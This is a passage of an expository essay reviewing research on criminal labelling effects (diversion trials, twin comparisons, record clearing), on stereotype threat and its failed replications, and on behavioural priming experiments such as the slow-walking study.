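Klein and his colleagues at the University of Southern California found a police department willing to assign juvenile cases at random. Lincoln, Teilmann and colleagues (1977) describe the trial in *Recidivism Rates of Diverted Juvenile Offenders*. It covered 306 young people whom officers might have either released or sent to court. Commanders used lists of random assignments to choose among four outcomes: releasing the youth, referring him or her to a counselling agency, making the same referral but paying the agency, or filing a petition in juvenile court. Paid agencies got $50 for at least six sessions and another $150 if the client was not arrested again within six months.

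| Outcome of the arrest | Number of youths | Arrested again within 6 months | Arrested again within 15 months | Later arrests per youth (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 81 | 28% | 37% | 0.85 |
| Counselling, agency unpaid | 88 | 32% | 45% | 1.31 |
| Counselling, agency paid | 55 | 35% | 58% | 1.95 |
| Juvenile court | 82 | 48% | 62% | 1.91 |

The last column adjusts for previous arrests, because some officers had ignored the lists and sent more youths with records to court. Even after this adjustment, youths who went to court had more than twice as many later arrests as those whom police released. This fits poorly with deterrence theory, which predicts that court reduces reoffending. But counselling from a paid agency did no better than court, which would be surprising if the stigma of court caused the later arrests.

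The researchers then asked the young people what offences they had committed, and managed to interview 115 of them, or 38 per cent. Those who had gone to court reported an average of 54 offences and those released reported 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among the same interviewees, the court group had 82 per cent more arrests. Police had caught them for 3.2 per cent of the offences they admitted, compared with 1.9 per cent for the released group. Lincoln and colleagues concluded that going to court had increased how often the police caught these young people but had little effect on how often they broke the law.

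Klein published a fuller analysis nine years later in *Labeling Theory and Delinquency Policy* (1986) and found support for some parts of labelling theory but not others. In a passage that Boers and colleagues quote, he wrote that "labelers are somehow responding to their own prior decisions".

*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) pooled this trial with 28 others for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Researchers had assigned the 7,304 young people in these trials, nearly always at random, either to go through the juvenile justice system or to be diverted to something milder. At the first follow-up, those who went through the system were slightly more likely to have reoffended (d = 0.11), but the difference could be chance. At the longest follow-up, the difference was 0.15, with a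 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.27. If 40 per cent of diverted youths reoffend, a d of 0.15 implies that about 47 per cent of those who go through the system do.

That average combines trials with quite different results. The difference was 0.16 when the alternative to court was a programme such as family counselling, but only 0.04 when it was release alone. Twelve trials from one group at Michigan State University, which had developed its own diversion programme, averaged 0.20, compared with 0.03 for all the others. Published trials found larger effects than unpublished ones. In the few trials from 1990 onwards, young people who went through the system did slightly better than those who did not, although two of those trials had serious problems with random assignment.

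First offenders are a particular difficulty for labelling theory, which implies that court should harm them most because they have the most to lose from a new label. In the three trials that admitted only first offenders, those who went to court reoffended less (d = 0.31). The interval includes zero, so three trials are too few to establish a benefit. Court seemed to do most harm to youths who already had long records.

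Petrosino and colleagues argue that the young people's behaviour really changed, because in five trials those who went through the system admitted to more offending. The average difference, 0.15, was not significant. The review gives a significant difference of 0.32 for one of the five, Klein's trial. However, that calculation assumes that researchers interviewed all 163 youths in the release and court groups. The 1977 report covers interviews with only 58 of them, and in a group that small a difference of 0.32 could easily be due to chance.

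Overall, the trials give good evidence that juvenile court does not reduce reoffending on average. They give much weaker evidence that it increases it.

### Comparing twins

Comparing twins is another way to address the selection problem, because they share a home, a neighbourhood and, if identical, their genes. Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, used a study that followed British twins born in 1994 and 1995. At 18, the twins answered questions in private about 13 kinds of misbehaviour in the past year, from lying and truancy to robbery. They reported about two kinds on average.

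The researchers compared twins in pairs where only one had been in trouble with the law. They examined three forms of trouble: a night in custody, a police caution or conviction before the age of 17, and an anti-social behaviour order (ASBO). Courts could impose ASBOs on people whose conduct alarmed their neighbours, without convicting them of a crime. Motz and colleagues call the ASBO an "archetypal label" because it publicly identified somebody as a likely source of trouble.

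| Contact with the justice system | Extra kinds of misbehaviour, no adjustment | Between twins, adjusted | Between identical twins, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night in custody | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| ASBO | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Caution or conviction before 17 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

All the differences favour labelling theory over deterrence, but the largest ones are the least reliable. Only 27 of the 1,903 twins had received an ASBO, and the estimate for identical twins depends on six pairs in which only one twin had received one. The researchers did not ask when the ASBO or the night in custody had happened. If either happened in the year before the interview, the misbehaviour may have led to the punishment.

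Official records gave dates for cautions and convictions, so the order of events is clear for those. Family background and earlier behaviour account for more than two-thirds of the original difference, and the remaining difference is less than one extra kind of misbehaviour. Among identical twins, it falls just short of statistical significance. Even this estimate may be too high, because the researchers adjusted for each twin's behaviour only at age 12. If one twin started getting into fights at 14 and received a caution at 15, the comparison would count the fighting as an effect of the caution.

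### Who avoids a felony conviction

The strongest evidence for a labelling effect comes from adults facing conviction for a felony, the more serious of the two main classes of crime in American law. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Courts there can offer first-time defendants deferred adjudication, in which the defendant admits guilt and spends some years under supervision in the community. If the defendant completes the supervision successfully, the judge dismisses the case without a conviction.

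The chance of getting this offer changed abruptly twice. In September 1994, a reform of the Texas penal code cut the rate of diversion for certain drug and property offences by 24 percentage points. In November 2007, voters unexpectedly rejected a plan to expand the jail, and diversion of low-risk defendants immediately rose by 18 percentage points. Defendants charged in the week before either date should be similar to those charged in the week after, so if reoffending changes abruptly on the same date as diversion, diversion is the likely cause.

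The researchers estimate the effect on an individual by dividing the jump in new convictions by the jump in the share of defendants who lost diversion. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of defendants charged just before the 1994 reform were later convicted of something else, and 46 per cent of those charged just after it. The reform took diversion away from only 24 in every 100 defendants, so the six extra convictions must come from those 24. For them, losing diversion raised the risk of a new conviction by 6/24, or 25 percentage points.

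Both times, diversion cut the chance of a new conviction over the next ten years by about 45 per cent and the number of new convictions by about 75 per cent. After the 1994 change, employment was 49 per cent (18 percentage points) higher among diverted defendants, and they earned about $85,000 more over ten years. The 2007 estimates for employment were also positive but not statistically significant. The 1994 effects were still present after 20 years and were largest among young black men who already had a conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence).

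The Harris County comparison comes unusually close to separating the effect of the label from that of the punishment. Most defendants who missed out on diversion in 1994 got probation, which worked the same way as diverted defendants' supervision, and the two groups spent the same amount of time behind bars. Diversion also made no difference to repeat offenders, who already had a felony record.

Fear of conviction alone probably doesn't explain why diverted defendants behaved well. A judge could convict them of the original offence if they broke the terms of their supervision, but completed agreements lasted 2.9 years on average and the benefits lasted far longer. Some defendants in 2007 faced no such threat because their cases were dismissed outright, and they did equally well. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel accept that a few years of enforced good behaviour might still have formed lasting habits.

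Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2024), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, reached a similar conclusion in Virginia using a different method. Court clerks there assign felony cases to judges in ways that have nothing to do with the defendant. Clerks may rotate the judges, go by whether the case number is odd or even, or draw coloured stickers from a can. Since some judges are stricter than others, two similar defendants can get different outcomes by luck.

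But judges choose among three outcomes: dismissal, conviction without prison or jail, and conviction with it. A judge who convicts more people may also lock up more people, so a difference in reoffending could come from the convictions or from the time locked up. The researchers therefore compare judges who convict at different rates but lock people up at the same rate. Suppose two judges each lock up 30 of every 100 defendants, but one dismisses 20 cases and the other dismisses ten. The stricter judge convicts ten more defendants without locking them up. If that judge's defendants later face more charges, those ten convictions are the likely reason.

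Compared with dismissal, a felony conviction without prison led to a large and lasting increase in new charges, convictions and prison sentences. Adding a prison or jail sentence reduced reoffending only in the first year, which is consistent with people committing fewer crimes while locked up.

The method can go wrong because two judges with the same imprisonment rate may imprison different people, so equal totals can hide differences in who receives each of the three outcomes. Humphries and colleagues tested for this problem and found it, but they argue that the resulting error is too small to reverse their conclusion about conviction. A second method that allows for the problem gave similar but smaller and less precise estimates. The researchers also cite work by Kamat, Norris and Pecenco, who used weaker assumptions and could not rule out a large effect of felony conviction in either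 direction.

Both studies concern borderline defendants, for whom a different date or judge would have changed the outcome. They don't show that punishment never deters, and in other settings deterrence seems to have the stronger effect. The economist Benjamin Hansen (2015) found that drivers just over the legal alcohol limit, who faced punishment, were less likely to be caught drink-driving again than drivers just under it.

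### Clearing the record

A felony record could lead to crime by keeping people out of work. Experiments with matched job applications show that employers discriminate, since applications that mention a criminal record get fewer replies. In Texas, the diverted defendants who found work mostly found it in industries that are harder to enter with a record. If the record alone were keeping people out of work, removing it should let them return to work.

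Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, tested this with tax data from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and a county in Texas. Federal law bars background-check companies from reporting charges more than seven years old that ended without a conviction, at least for jobs paying under $75,000. In Maryland the limit also covers convictions. A 2018 Pennsylvania law automatically sealed many charges, some only 18 months old. Employment did not rise on average after the record disappeared under any of these rules.

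The exception was gig work, such as driving for a ride-sharing company. These companies run background checks but take little interest in an applicant's work history. The researchers suspect that people lose work soon after they get a record, and that by the time it disappears, the gaps in their employment deter other employers.

*Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (2023), an earlier study by the same economists, Agan, Garin and colleagues, helps explain why such policies can look more successful than they are. Officials in San Joaquin County, California, reduced old felonies to misdemeanours in an almost random order. People who got the reduction without asking were no more likely to work afterwards. Those who had probably asked for it were more likely to work, perhaps because they were already looking for a job.

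These results are compatible with the large effects in Harris County, where diverted defendants avoided a conviction from the start. But they show only that removing a record late does not help, so the Harris County effects could have other explanations. Neither study by Agan and colleagues measured whether people with cleared records committed fewer crimes.

### Friends and support

Rowan, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling effects of initial juvenile justice system processing decision*, studied the third mechanism, deviant company. They followed young people after a first offence and compared those who went through juvenile court with those handled informally, adjusting for other differences. Over the next three years, the court group made more new friends who had been in trouble or used drugs, and fewer who had not. Both groups dropped similar numbers of existing friends. This fits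 the idea that a label restricts who will befriend someone, but the young people were not randomly assigned, and those already drifting towards friends who broke the law may have been more likely to end up in court.

Diversion often brings help as well as avoiding a label, and the help may explain part of the fall in reoffending. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, global review finds* reports two reviews that the British charity released in 2025. Informal diversion, which leaves a child without a criminal record, reduced reoffending by an average of 30 per cent in nine studies. Formal diversion, such as a youth caution, reduced it by 14 per cent in 35 studies with almost 100,000 children. The larger reduction may not be due to the missing record, because informal schemes may include one-to-one counselling, drug awareness courses or job training,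 and the two figures come from different studies of different children.

Support cannot explain all the results, because the young people in Klein's trial who received no intervention had the fewest later arrests. Support is also a less likely explanation in Harris County, where both groups had the same kind of supervision.

### More arrests without more crime

The word "recidivism" usually refers to a new arrest, charge or conviction. Each depends on what police, prosecutors and judges do as well as on what the person does. Officers recognize people they have arrested before, and prosecutors may pursue a charge against someone with a record that they would drop against someone without one. Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, call this secondary sanctioning, in contrast to Lemert's secondary deviance.

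The clearest measurements since Klein's come from Boers and colleagues, who had both police or court records and confidential questionnaires for teenagers in Peterborough, England, and Duisburg, Germany. They compared teenagers who had come to the attention of the authorities at about 15, mostly for the first time, with others who were similar in dozens of ways, including how much crime they had already admitted to.

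A year later, the share who admitted to any offence was 4 percentage points higher among those with earlier official contact in Peterborough and 2 points higher in Duisburg, differences that could easily be due to chance. But the share who had come to official notice again was 23 points higher in Peterborough and 15 points higher in Duisburg. Most of the original contacts had ended in a caution or something similar, so even mild official contact seems to make further contact more likely.

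The samples included only 37 officially registered teenagers in Peterborough and 88 in Duisburg, too few to rule out a 10-point rise in offending. People who have been in trouble may also be less candid in questionnaires. Still, the difference between the two measures is large and closely resembles what Klein's group found in California decades earlier.

Among adults, higher recorded reoffending may partly reflect a harsher official response rather than more crime. Humphries and colleagues had only official records from Virginia. They compared types of offence and measures of recidivism, but could not tell whether convicted people committed more crimes or met with a harsher response. In Harris County the effect also appeared in jail bookings, which reflect arrests, so prosecutors' decisions cannot account for it, though police attention might account for some of it. The rise in employment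 is harder to explain by police attention because it comes from earnings records.

### How much is left for self-image

Tannenbaum and Lemert thought that labelled people come to see themselves as the label describes them. This part of the theory most resembles a self-fulfilling private belief, and it has the least support from strong study designs. If a new self-image were a powerful cause of crime, young people who went to court should have admitted to clearly more offences than those the police released. In Klein's trial and in the two European cities, the differences were small, and chance could explain them.

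The twin study gives more support to the idea that a label changes behaviour by changing how people see themselves, because it measured conduct directly and found somewhat more misbehaviour in the twin with a record. But lost friends or a ruined reputation at school could produce the same result. The large effects in Texas were on jobs as well as crime, which suggests that other people's reactions to the conviction mattered. In San Joaquin County, researchers wrote to tell some people that their felony was now a misdemeanour. Their employment did not rise, though it might have if they had been holding themselves back because they thought of themselves as felons.

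To properly test whether a criminal label leads people to reoffend by changing what they believe about themselves, researchers would have to give people a label that nobody else knew about. They cannot ethically convince a teenager that he is a born criminal, so they have relied on surveys and interviews. The criminologist Shadd Maruna found that persistent offenders tend to tell their life stories as what he called a "condemnation script", in which they have no real choice but to go on offending. They may offend because they believe this. But a man who has been turned down for work many times and whom the local police know by name may also be describing his prospects fairly accurately.

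## Stereotype threat and test performance

Stereotype threat is the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. People who come to see themselves as criminals may live up to that label, but stereotype threat is supposed to affect even people who completely reject a label. For example, a woman taking a mathematics exam may know that many people expect women to be bad at mathematics. Even if she disagrees, worrying about proving them right may leave her with less attention for the questions. She may then get a lower mark and seem to confirm the stereotype.

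### Steele and Aronson's experiments

Black students at American universities tend to get lower grades than white students with the same score on the SAT, a college admission test. Weaker preparation does not easily explain this, because SAT scores should already reflect it. *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans* (Steele and Aronson, 1995) suggested that stereotype threat was part of the reason.

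In Steele and Aronson's first experiment, 114 Stanford students had half an hour to answer 30 hard verbal questions, nearly all from study guides for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. The researchers told a third of the students, chosen at random, that this was a "genuine test of your verbal abilities and limitations". They told another third that they were studying how people solve problems and would not evaluate anyone's ability. They told the rest much the same and encouraged them to treat the test as a challenge.

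After an adjustment for SAT scores, Black students who were told that the test measured ability got fewer answers right than other Black students and than white students given the same instructions. The theory also predicts that the instructions will affect Black students' scores more than white students' scores, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 40 women, did find a significant difference of this kind. Ten women were in each group, and the figures are adjusted for SAT scores:

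| Group | Questions completed | Correct answers, as a share of those attempted | Seconds per question (first five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, told it tests ability | 12.4 | 39% | 94 |
| Black, told it does not | 18.5 | 49% | 71 |
| White, told it tests ability | 20.9 | 49% | 73 |
| White, told it does not | 21.5 | 44% | 71 |

In the fourth experiment, no student was told that the test measured ability. A form handed out before the test asked half of the students for their race, and this was the only difference between the two groups. Black students who had to state their race got fewer answers right than Black students who did not.

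With only ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant, and the difference in correct answers between the two groups of Black women in the second experiment was about 1.1. The fourth experiment, which had 11 students in each group, also shows how much such figures can vary. Black students completed about 12 questions if they had stated their race and 15 if they had not. White students completed about 20 if they had stated their race and 13 if they had not, a bigger change than in the group that was supposed to be under threat.

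### Women and mathematics

Spencer, Steele and Quinn applied stereotype threat to gender in *Stereotype Threat and Women's Math Performance* (1999). Among students who were good at math, women did worse than men on a hard test but not on an easier one. In a second experiment, the researchers told some students that men and women usually got different results on the hard test, and women again did worse than men. When the researchers said the test showed no gender differences, women did about as well as men. Each of the paper's three experiments had fewer than 70 participants.

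Such experiments need to compare men and women as well as different instructions. Stoet and Geary (2012) explain that the critical test is whether the gap between men and women shrinks when the threat is removed. If both sexes do better with gentler instructions, the cause may be ordinary exam nerves.

### How worry could lower a score

Steele and Aronson suggested that threat might lower scores by distracting students with worries, making them too cautious, or leading them to expect failure and stop trying. Their third experiment looked for signs of threat in students who expected a hard verbal test but never took it. Black students who thought the test would measure their ability were more likely to complete word fragments with race-related words, such as "race" or "minority". They also reported sleeping about two hours less than Black students who did not expect an ability test, which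 the researchers interpreted as preparing an excuse for a poor score. Only a quarter of them gave their race on a form where this was optional, while everyone in the other groups did.

The instructions affected these students, but questionnaires in the second experiment showed no difference in anxiety or distracting thoughts. Steele and Aronson suggested that the questionnaires may have come too late to detect one. Even so, the experiment did not show that the feeling of threat caused the lower scores.

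Toni Schmader and Michael Johns tried to explain the effect through working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, such as a digit to carry in a sum. If worry uses up working memory, it should impair hard calculations more than easy ones. In three experiments, they found that women and Latino students remembered less in a working memory task after a reminder of a relevant stereotype. Among women, this loss statistically accounted for their lower mathematics scores. Schmader and Johns also cite an experiment in which white men did worse at mathematics when they expected to be compared with Asian men, so a person need not belong to a generally stigmatised group to be affected.

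Steele (1997) argued that stereotype threat is strongest for people who care about the subject, because they have the most to lose. Over time, they may protect themselves by ceasing to care about it, which would lower their achievement even if the threat had no effect during exams.

### The dispute over SAT scores

In the 1995 experiments, Black and white students scored equally without the threat only after their scores were adjusted for SAT scores. Many readers wrongly took this to show that the two groups do equally well once the threat is gone. In the first experiment, the average verbal SAT score was 592 for Black students and 632 for white students. If 20 SAT points went with one more correct answer on the test, equal adjusted scores would mean that white students actually got two more answers right on average. If Black students under threat scored three lower after adjustment, the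 actual gap would be five.

The experiments therefore suggest that threat widened an existing gap, not that removing it closed the gap. In *Is Stereotype Threat Overcooked, Overstated, and Oversold?* (2015), Lee Jussim compares this mistake to saying that Tampa and Anchorage are equally warm after adjusting for the previous day's temperatures. He credits the point to Sackett, Hardison and Cullen (2004). Steele and Aronson replied that they regretted any confusion and accepted that Black students would still have scored lower without the adjustment. Tomeh and Sackett wrote *Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat* (2022) because writers were still making the mistake.

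Jelte Wicherts raised a more technical objection in *Stereotype threat research and the assumptions underlying analysis of covariance* (2005). Adjusting for SAT scores works properly only if they predict test results in the same way for every group. But if stereotype threat is real, it probably lowered Black students' SAT scores too, and by more for some students than for others. In that case, the usual method of testing for stereotype threat is unreliable.

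The theory also implies that when the threat is gone, Black students should do better than white students with the same SAT scores, because the Black students' scores understate their ability. In the 1995 experiments, they did only about as well as those white students. Walton and Spencer (2009) combined data from almost 19,000 students and reported that, when the threat was low, students from stereotyped groups did better than others with the same past results. This is the strongest statistical evidence for the theory, but it depends on the reliability of the experiments and programmes they pooled.

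### Shrinking estimates

Nguyen and Ryan (2008) pooled the early experiments and found that stereotype threat lowered scores by an average of d = 0.26, or about 4 points on a test scaled like IQ, which was far less than in the first papers. Stoet and Geary (2012) examined attempts to repeat the 1999 result on women and mathematics. They found that 55 per cent had succeeded, but half of those successes relied on adjusting for earlier mathematics scores. Only 30 per cent of the experiments without such adjustments succeeded.

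Flore and Wicherts (2015) focused on schoolgirls and found an average effect of 0.22 across 47 comparisons. Inglis and O'Hagan (2022) cite this figure for mathematics tests in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*. But Flore and Wicherts also found signs of publication bias. According to Jussim's summary of their results, the effect appeared mainly in small studies and disappeared or reversed in large ones. So the true average is probably well below 0.22.

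Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) asked how much stereotype threat could matter in college admission or job tests. Many experiments use instructions that no real examiner would give, such as an announcement that one sex does worse. When the researchers kept only conditions that could occur in a real test, they found an effect of 0.14 across 45 samples with 3,532 people. In the few studies that took place during real tests or paid people to do well, estimates ranged from zero to 0.14. The researchers also found evidence of publication bias, so even 0.14 may be too high.

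Researchers have also run experiments in real exams. *Hidden Figures: Replication Failures in the Stereotype Threat Literature* (2017) describes how Lawrence Stricker and William Ward, prompted by Steele and Aronson's fourth experiment, asked some candidates for their gender and ethnicity before a test and others afterwards. In large samples, they found no difference they thought big enough to matter. Danaher and Crandall reanalysed the figures and disagreed, calculating that moving the questions to the end could help nearly 5,000 more American women a year earn college credit in calculus. Inglis and O'Hagan tried the change in a British mathematics competition for schoolchildren, with a preregistered analysis, and found no sign of the predicted benefit.

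A Dutch registered report, whose plan a journal had approved in advance, tested 2,064 high school pupils aged 13 and 14. It found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores, even among the girls expected to be most vulnerable, such as those who cared most about mathematics or were most anxious about it.

### The replication of Johns, Schmader and Martens

In an influential experiment published in 2005, Michael Johns, Toni Schmader and Andy Martens gave three groups of men and women the same difficult mathematics problems. The first group heard that they were doing a problem-solving exercise, and the second that they were taking a mathematics test that would compare the sexes. The third group heard about the test and also learned what stereotype threat was and that it might make women anxious. Women did worse than men only in the second group, so explaining stereotype threat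 seemed to prevent its effect.

Schmader gave her original materials and data to the researchers who repeated the experiment and advised them on the design. *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues, 2026) describes eight replications with 1,502 participants. A later version of the manuscript includes nine replications with 1,709 participants and has the same conclusion.

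| | Original experiment | Eight replications |
|---|---|---|
| Sample for the effect on women | 45 | 822 |
| Effect of threat (d) | −0.82 | −0.006 |
| 95 per cent interval | −1.45 to −0.18 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

A d of −0.006 is less than a tenth of a point on a test scaled like IQ. The replication's interval does not overlap the original study's. It also excludes the average of 0.22 from the earlier meta-analysis of girls, so the replication casts doubt on more than the original experiment.

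Women scored lower than men overall (d = −0.37), but the gap did not depend significantly on how the researchers introduced the test. The effect of threat also did not depend on the laboratory or the mix of men and women taking part.

Stoevenbelt and colleagues wrote new mathematics tests because they did not know how the American questions would work in Europe. They accept that the new tests may not have been hard enough to produce stereotype threat, but difficulty was hard to judge because many participants ran out of time. Another limitation is that all the participants were students in the United States or western Europe.

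Spencer, who reviewed the replication and recommended publishing it, raises another problem in a comment on a blog post by the psychologist Mary Murphy. He had seen a preregistered reanalysis that selected participants in the same way as the original experiment, as Schmader had wanted from the start, and he writes that its results are "much less clear". The reanalysis deserves attention, but a less clear result does not establish an effect. Analyzing only some of the participants gives a less precise answer, and preregistration offers less protection if researchers already know the main result.

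### Race

The null results for women do not show whether stereotype threat affects Black students. The stereotypes differ, and Nguyen and Ryan found a somewhat larger effect on difficult tests for ethnic minorities (0.43) than for women (0.36). But most of the experiments on race were also small. Jussim also cites the law professor Amy Wax's criticism that the participants mostly came from highly selective universities and were not typical of Black students.

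Alston and colleagues found no stereotype threat effect at a historically Black university. This is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because Black students there are surrounded mainly by other Black students and may worry less about confirming a stereotype than Steele and Aronson's participants at Stanford did.

A much larger test is under way. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, planned to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. According to its description of *PSA005*, the researchers chose three procedures that should increase threat and three that should reduce it. The design is adaptive, so results from early participants help determine which procedures later ones receive. This design should give the theory a fair test, because defenders could not easily blame a null result on one badly chosen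 set of instructions.

There are no published results yet. In December 2024 the Accelerator reported that the team was working on final analyses. Murphy, one of the collaborators, wrote in early 2026 that perhaps the largest test among Black students was still in progress. Until its results are published, there is no precise estimate of the effect for Black students, the group whose performance the theory was first developed to explain.

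### The defence, and how much of it can be tested

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who had edited a book on stereotype threat, turned against the theory in *Revisiting Stereotype Threat*. He admitted that he and many colleagues had used research practices that now looked "borderline dishonest". A newsletter republished the essay in early 2026, and Murphy replied the same day in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

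Murphy argues that critics confuse stereotype threat with one of its possible results. She defines it as the worry that others will judge you by a stereotype, which may or may not lower a test score. She cites nine studies, with more than 8,500 participants, that found this worry among people of many races, religions, ages and political views. Inzlicht (2026), in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, asks when the theory stopped being about gaps in test results and became about "how people feel in uncomfortable rooms". A critic commenting on Murphy's post, probably Jussim, makes the same complaint and offers to bet that the average effect in the coming study on race will be below r = 0.10, or a d of about 0.2.

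Both sides can quote the 1995 paper. Steele and Aronson defined stereotype threat as "being at risk of confirming" a stereotype, and a person can be at risk without doing worse. But they also wrote that their "principal hypothesis" was that the threat may interfere with intellectual functioning, particularly in standardised tests. Spencer replies that Steele's first article on the theory, in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1992, was about achievement at school, not test scores. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the threat lowers test scores. Many people certainly do worry about confirming a stereotype, but the worry fulfils the stereotype only if it also lowers their results, and surveys of people's worries do not measure that.

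Murphy says that stereotype threat lowers performance only if people are worried about the stereotype, the test is very hard, and their future or identity is at stake. She adds that people may do better under threat if the test is easy, because they are keen to disprove the stereotype. Lower, equal and higher scores can therefore all fit the theory unless researchers say beforehand which to expect. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication report, calls for researchers to make such predictions.

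Researchers can easily check whether difficulty matters by measuring how hard a test is for each group and randomly assigning people to harder or easier versions. Repeating the 2005 experiment with harder questions would answer the main objection to the replication, and finding an effect would considerably strengthen the theory.

The effect of high stakes is harder to study. If high stakes strengthened stereotype threat, its effects should be larger in real exams than in laboratories, but the estimates are smaller. A defender could reply that everyone in a real exam knows it measures ability, so moving a question about race to the end hardly reduces the threat. This is a fair criticism of Stricker and Ward's method, but a weaker defence of the original experiments, whose participants received $10 for an hour's work and had little else at stake beyond pride.

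Murphy also suggests that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, partly because of research on stereotype threat. She cites a meta-analysis, accepted for publication, in which effects on women's scores have shrunk over time while effects on Black people's scores have persisted. Someone who appears to be Inzlicht replied under Inzlicht's essay that psychologists who have measured these stereotypes found them fairly weak and little changed over recent decades. Large studies from the 1990s are a better test than either argument, because the stereotypes should still have been strong then. Stricker and Ward collected their data in that period and found little effect.

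Better methods could also make effects shrink, and Murphy says that researchers in the field have adopted them. But Booth (2025), in *An investigation of stereotype threat as an insight into the replication crisis*, checked papers on women and mathematics and found no significant improvement in most features of their methods and reporting between 2001 and 2023. This may weaken the case that better methods explain the decline, but it also gives readers less reason to trust the newer positive results.

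The last part of the defence concerns field interventions, which Spencer says Steele regarded as a central test from the beginning. In 1992 Steele predicted that Black pupils would achieve more in schools that made them feel valued and capable, and Spencer says that such programmes have worked. Murphy cites gains in motivation and grades from newer programmes that encourage students to see their background as a strength.

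Randomised trials can show whether these programmes help, and the programmes could be worth having even if the theory is wrong. But the trials do not isolate stereotype threat. A school that shows pupils it values them may also teach them better, and a student who feels more welcome may work harder for reasons unrelated to any stereotype. A fair test would change only how much pupils fear confirming the stereotype, measure that fear, and check whether the pupils whose fear fell were those whose results improved.

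## Behavioural priming and the replication crisis

Behavioural priming is the claim that subtle exposure to an idea changes a person's later behaviour without their noticing. In one famous experiment, students who had read words about old age walked more slowly down a corridor. If stereotype threat lowers test scores, it does so through worry about what other people think, whereas priming requires no worry or belief. If priming effects are real, a description could influence anyone who reads it, even someone it does not describe.

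### From recognising words to acting on them

The theory extends a well-established finding about reading. People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse" than if they have just seen an unrelated word such as "cat". Psychologists call this semantic priming. The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one partly activates the others (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*). Semantic priming occurs even when the first word appears too briefly for people to see it consciously. A 2009 meta-analysis, cited in *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), found an average effect of d = 0.80 in such experiments.

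Behavioural priming adds several steps. Words such as "bingo" and "wrinkle" activate the stereotype of old people, which activates the idea of slowness, which makes the reader walk slowly. To explain the last step, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, drew on the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that imagining a movement "awakens in some degree the actual movement". They also argued that people use the same mental representations to understand an action and to perform it. On this theory, the effect can occur even when people are aware of the words, as long as they do not realise that the words could influence them.

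Semantic priming is good evidence that a word activates related ideas, but not that those ideas change behaviour. People recognise a word almost immediately after seeing a related one. They walk down a corridor later, and their speed also depends on other things, such as whether they are late for a class.

### Walking down a corridor

Bargh and colleagues gave 30 New York University students what looked like a language test, in which they made sentences from sets of scrambled words. For some students, chosen at random, the sets included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "grey" and "bingo", but none about slowness. The others had neutral words. As each student left, a colleague of the experimenter secretly timed the first 9.75 metres of the walk to the lift. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the researchers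 repeated the experiment with 30 more students, the times were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

In another of the paper's experiments, students who were not black saw faces on a screen too briefly to notice them. Those shown black faces reacted with more hostility when the computer seemed to lose their work. The paper discusses how this could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies. If seeing a black person makes someone slightly more hostile, the black person may respond with hostility too and seem to confirm a stereotype.

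If the two groups in each walking experiment were the same size, the effects were about d = 1.0 and d = 0.8. With 15 people in each group, a d below about 0.75 would not have been significant.

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, timing them with hidden infrared sensors. The experimenters did not know which students had seen the old-age words. The students who had seen them took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, so there was no sign that the words slowed walking.

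Doyen and colleagues then recruited ten new experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. This time the experimenters knew which words each of the 50 participants had seen.

| What experimenters expected | Words | Infrared sensors | Experimenter's stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Old age | 6.95 s | 7.25 s |
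| Slower walking | Neutral | 6.52 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Old age | 6.07 s | 5.80 s |
| Faster walking | Neutral | 6.01 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors showed that the words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded it on their stopwatches, but the sensors showed no such change. This recalls Rosenthal's students and their supposedly bright rats, but expectation alone does not explain why participants slowed down when expected to but did not speed up. Doyen and colleagues suggest that the words and some cue in the experimenter's manner worked together.

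That explanation is uncertain because it rests on about a dozen people in each group and only five experimenters with each expectation. It also might not apply to the original study, where the person with the stopwatch did not know which words the students had seen. The experimenter who handed out the tests in that study picked them at random from sealed packets, though Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the page was enough to identify the version. Their null result from 120 people is the more reliable of their two findings.

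### The replication crisis

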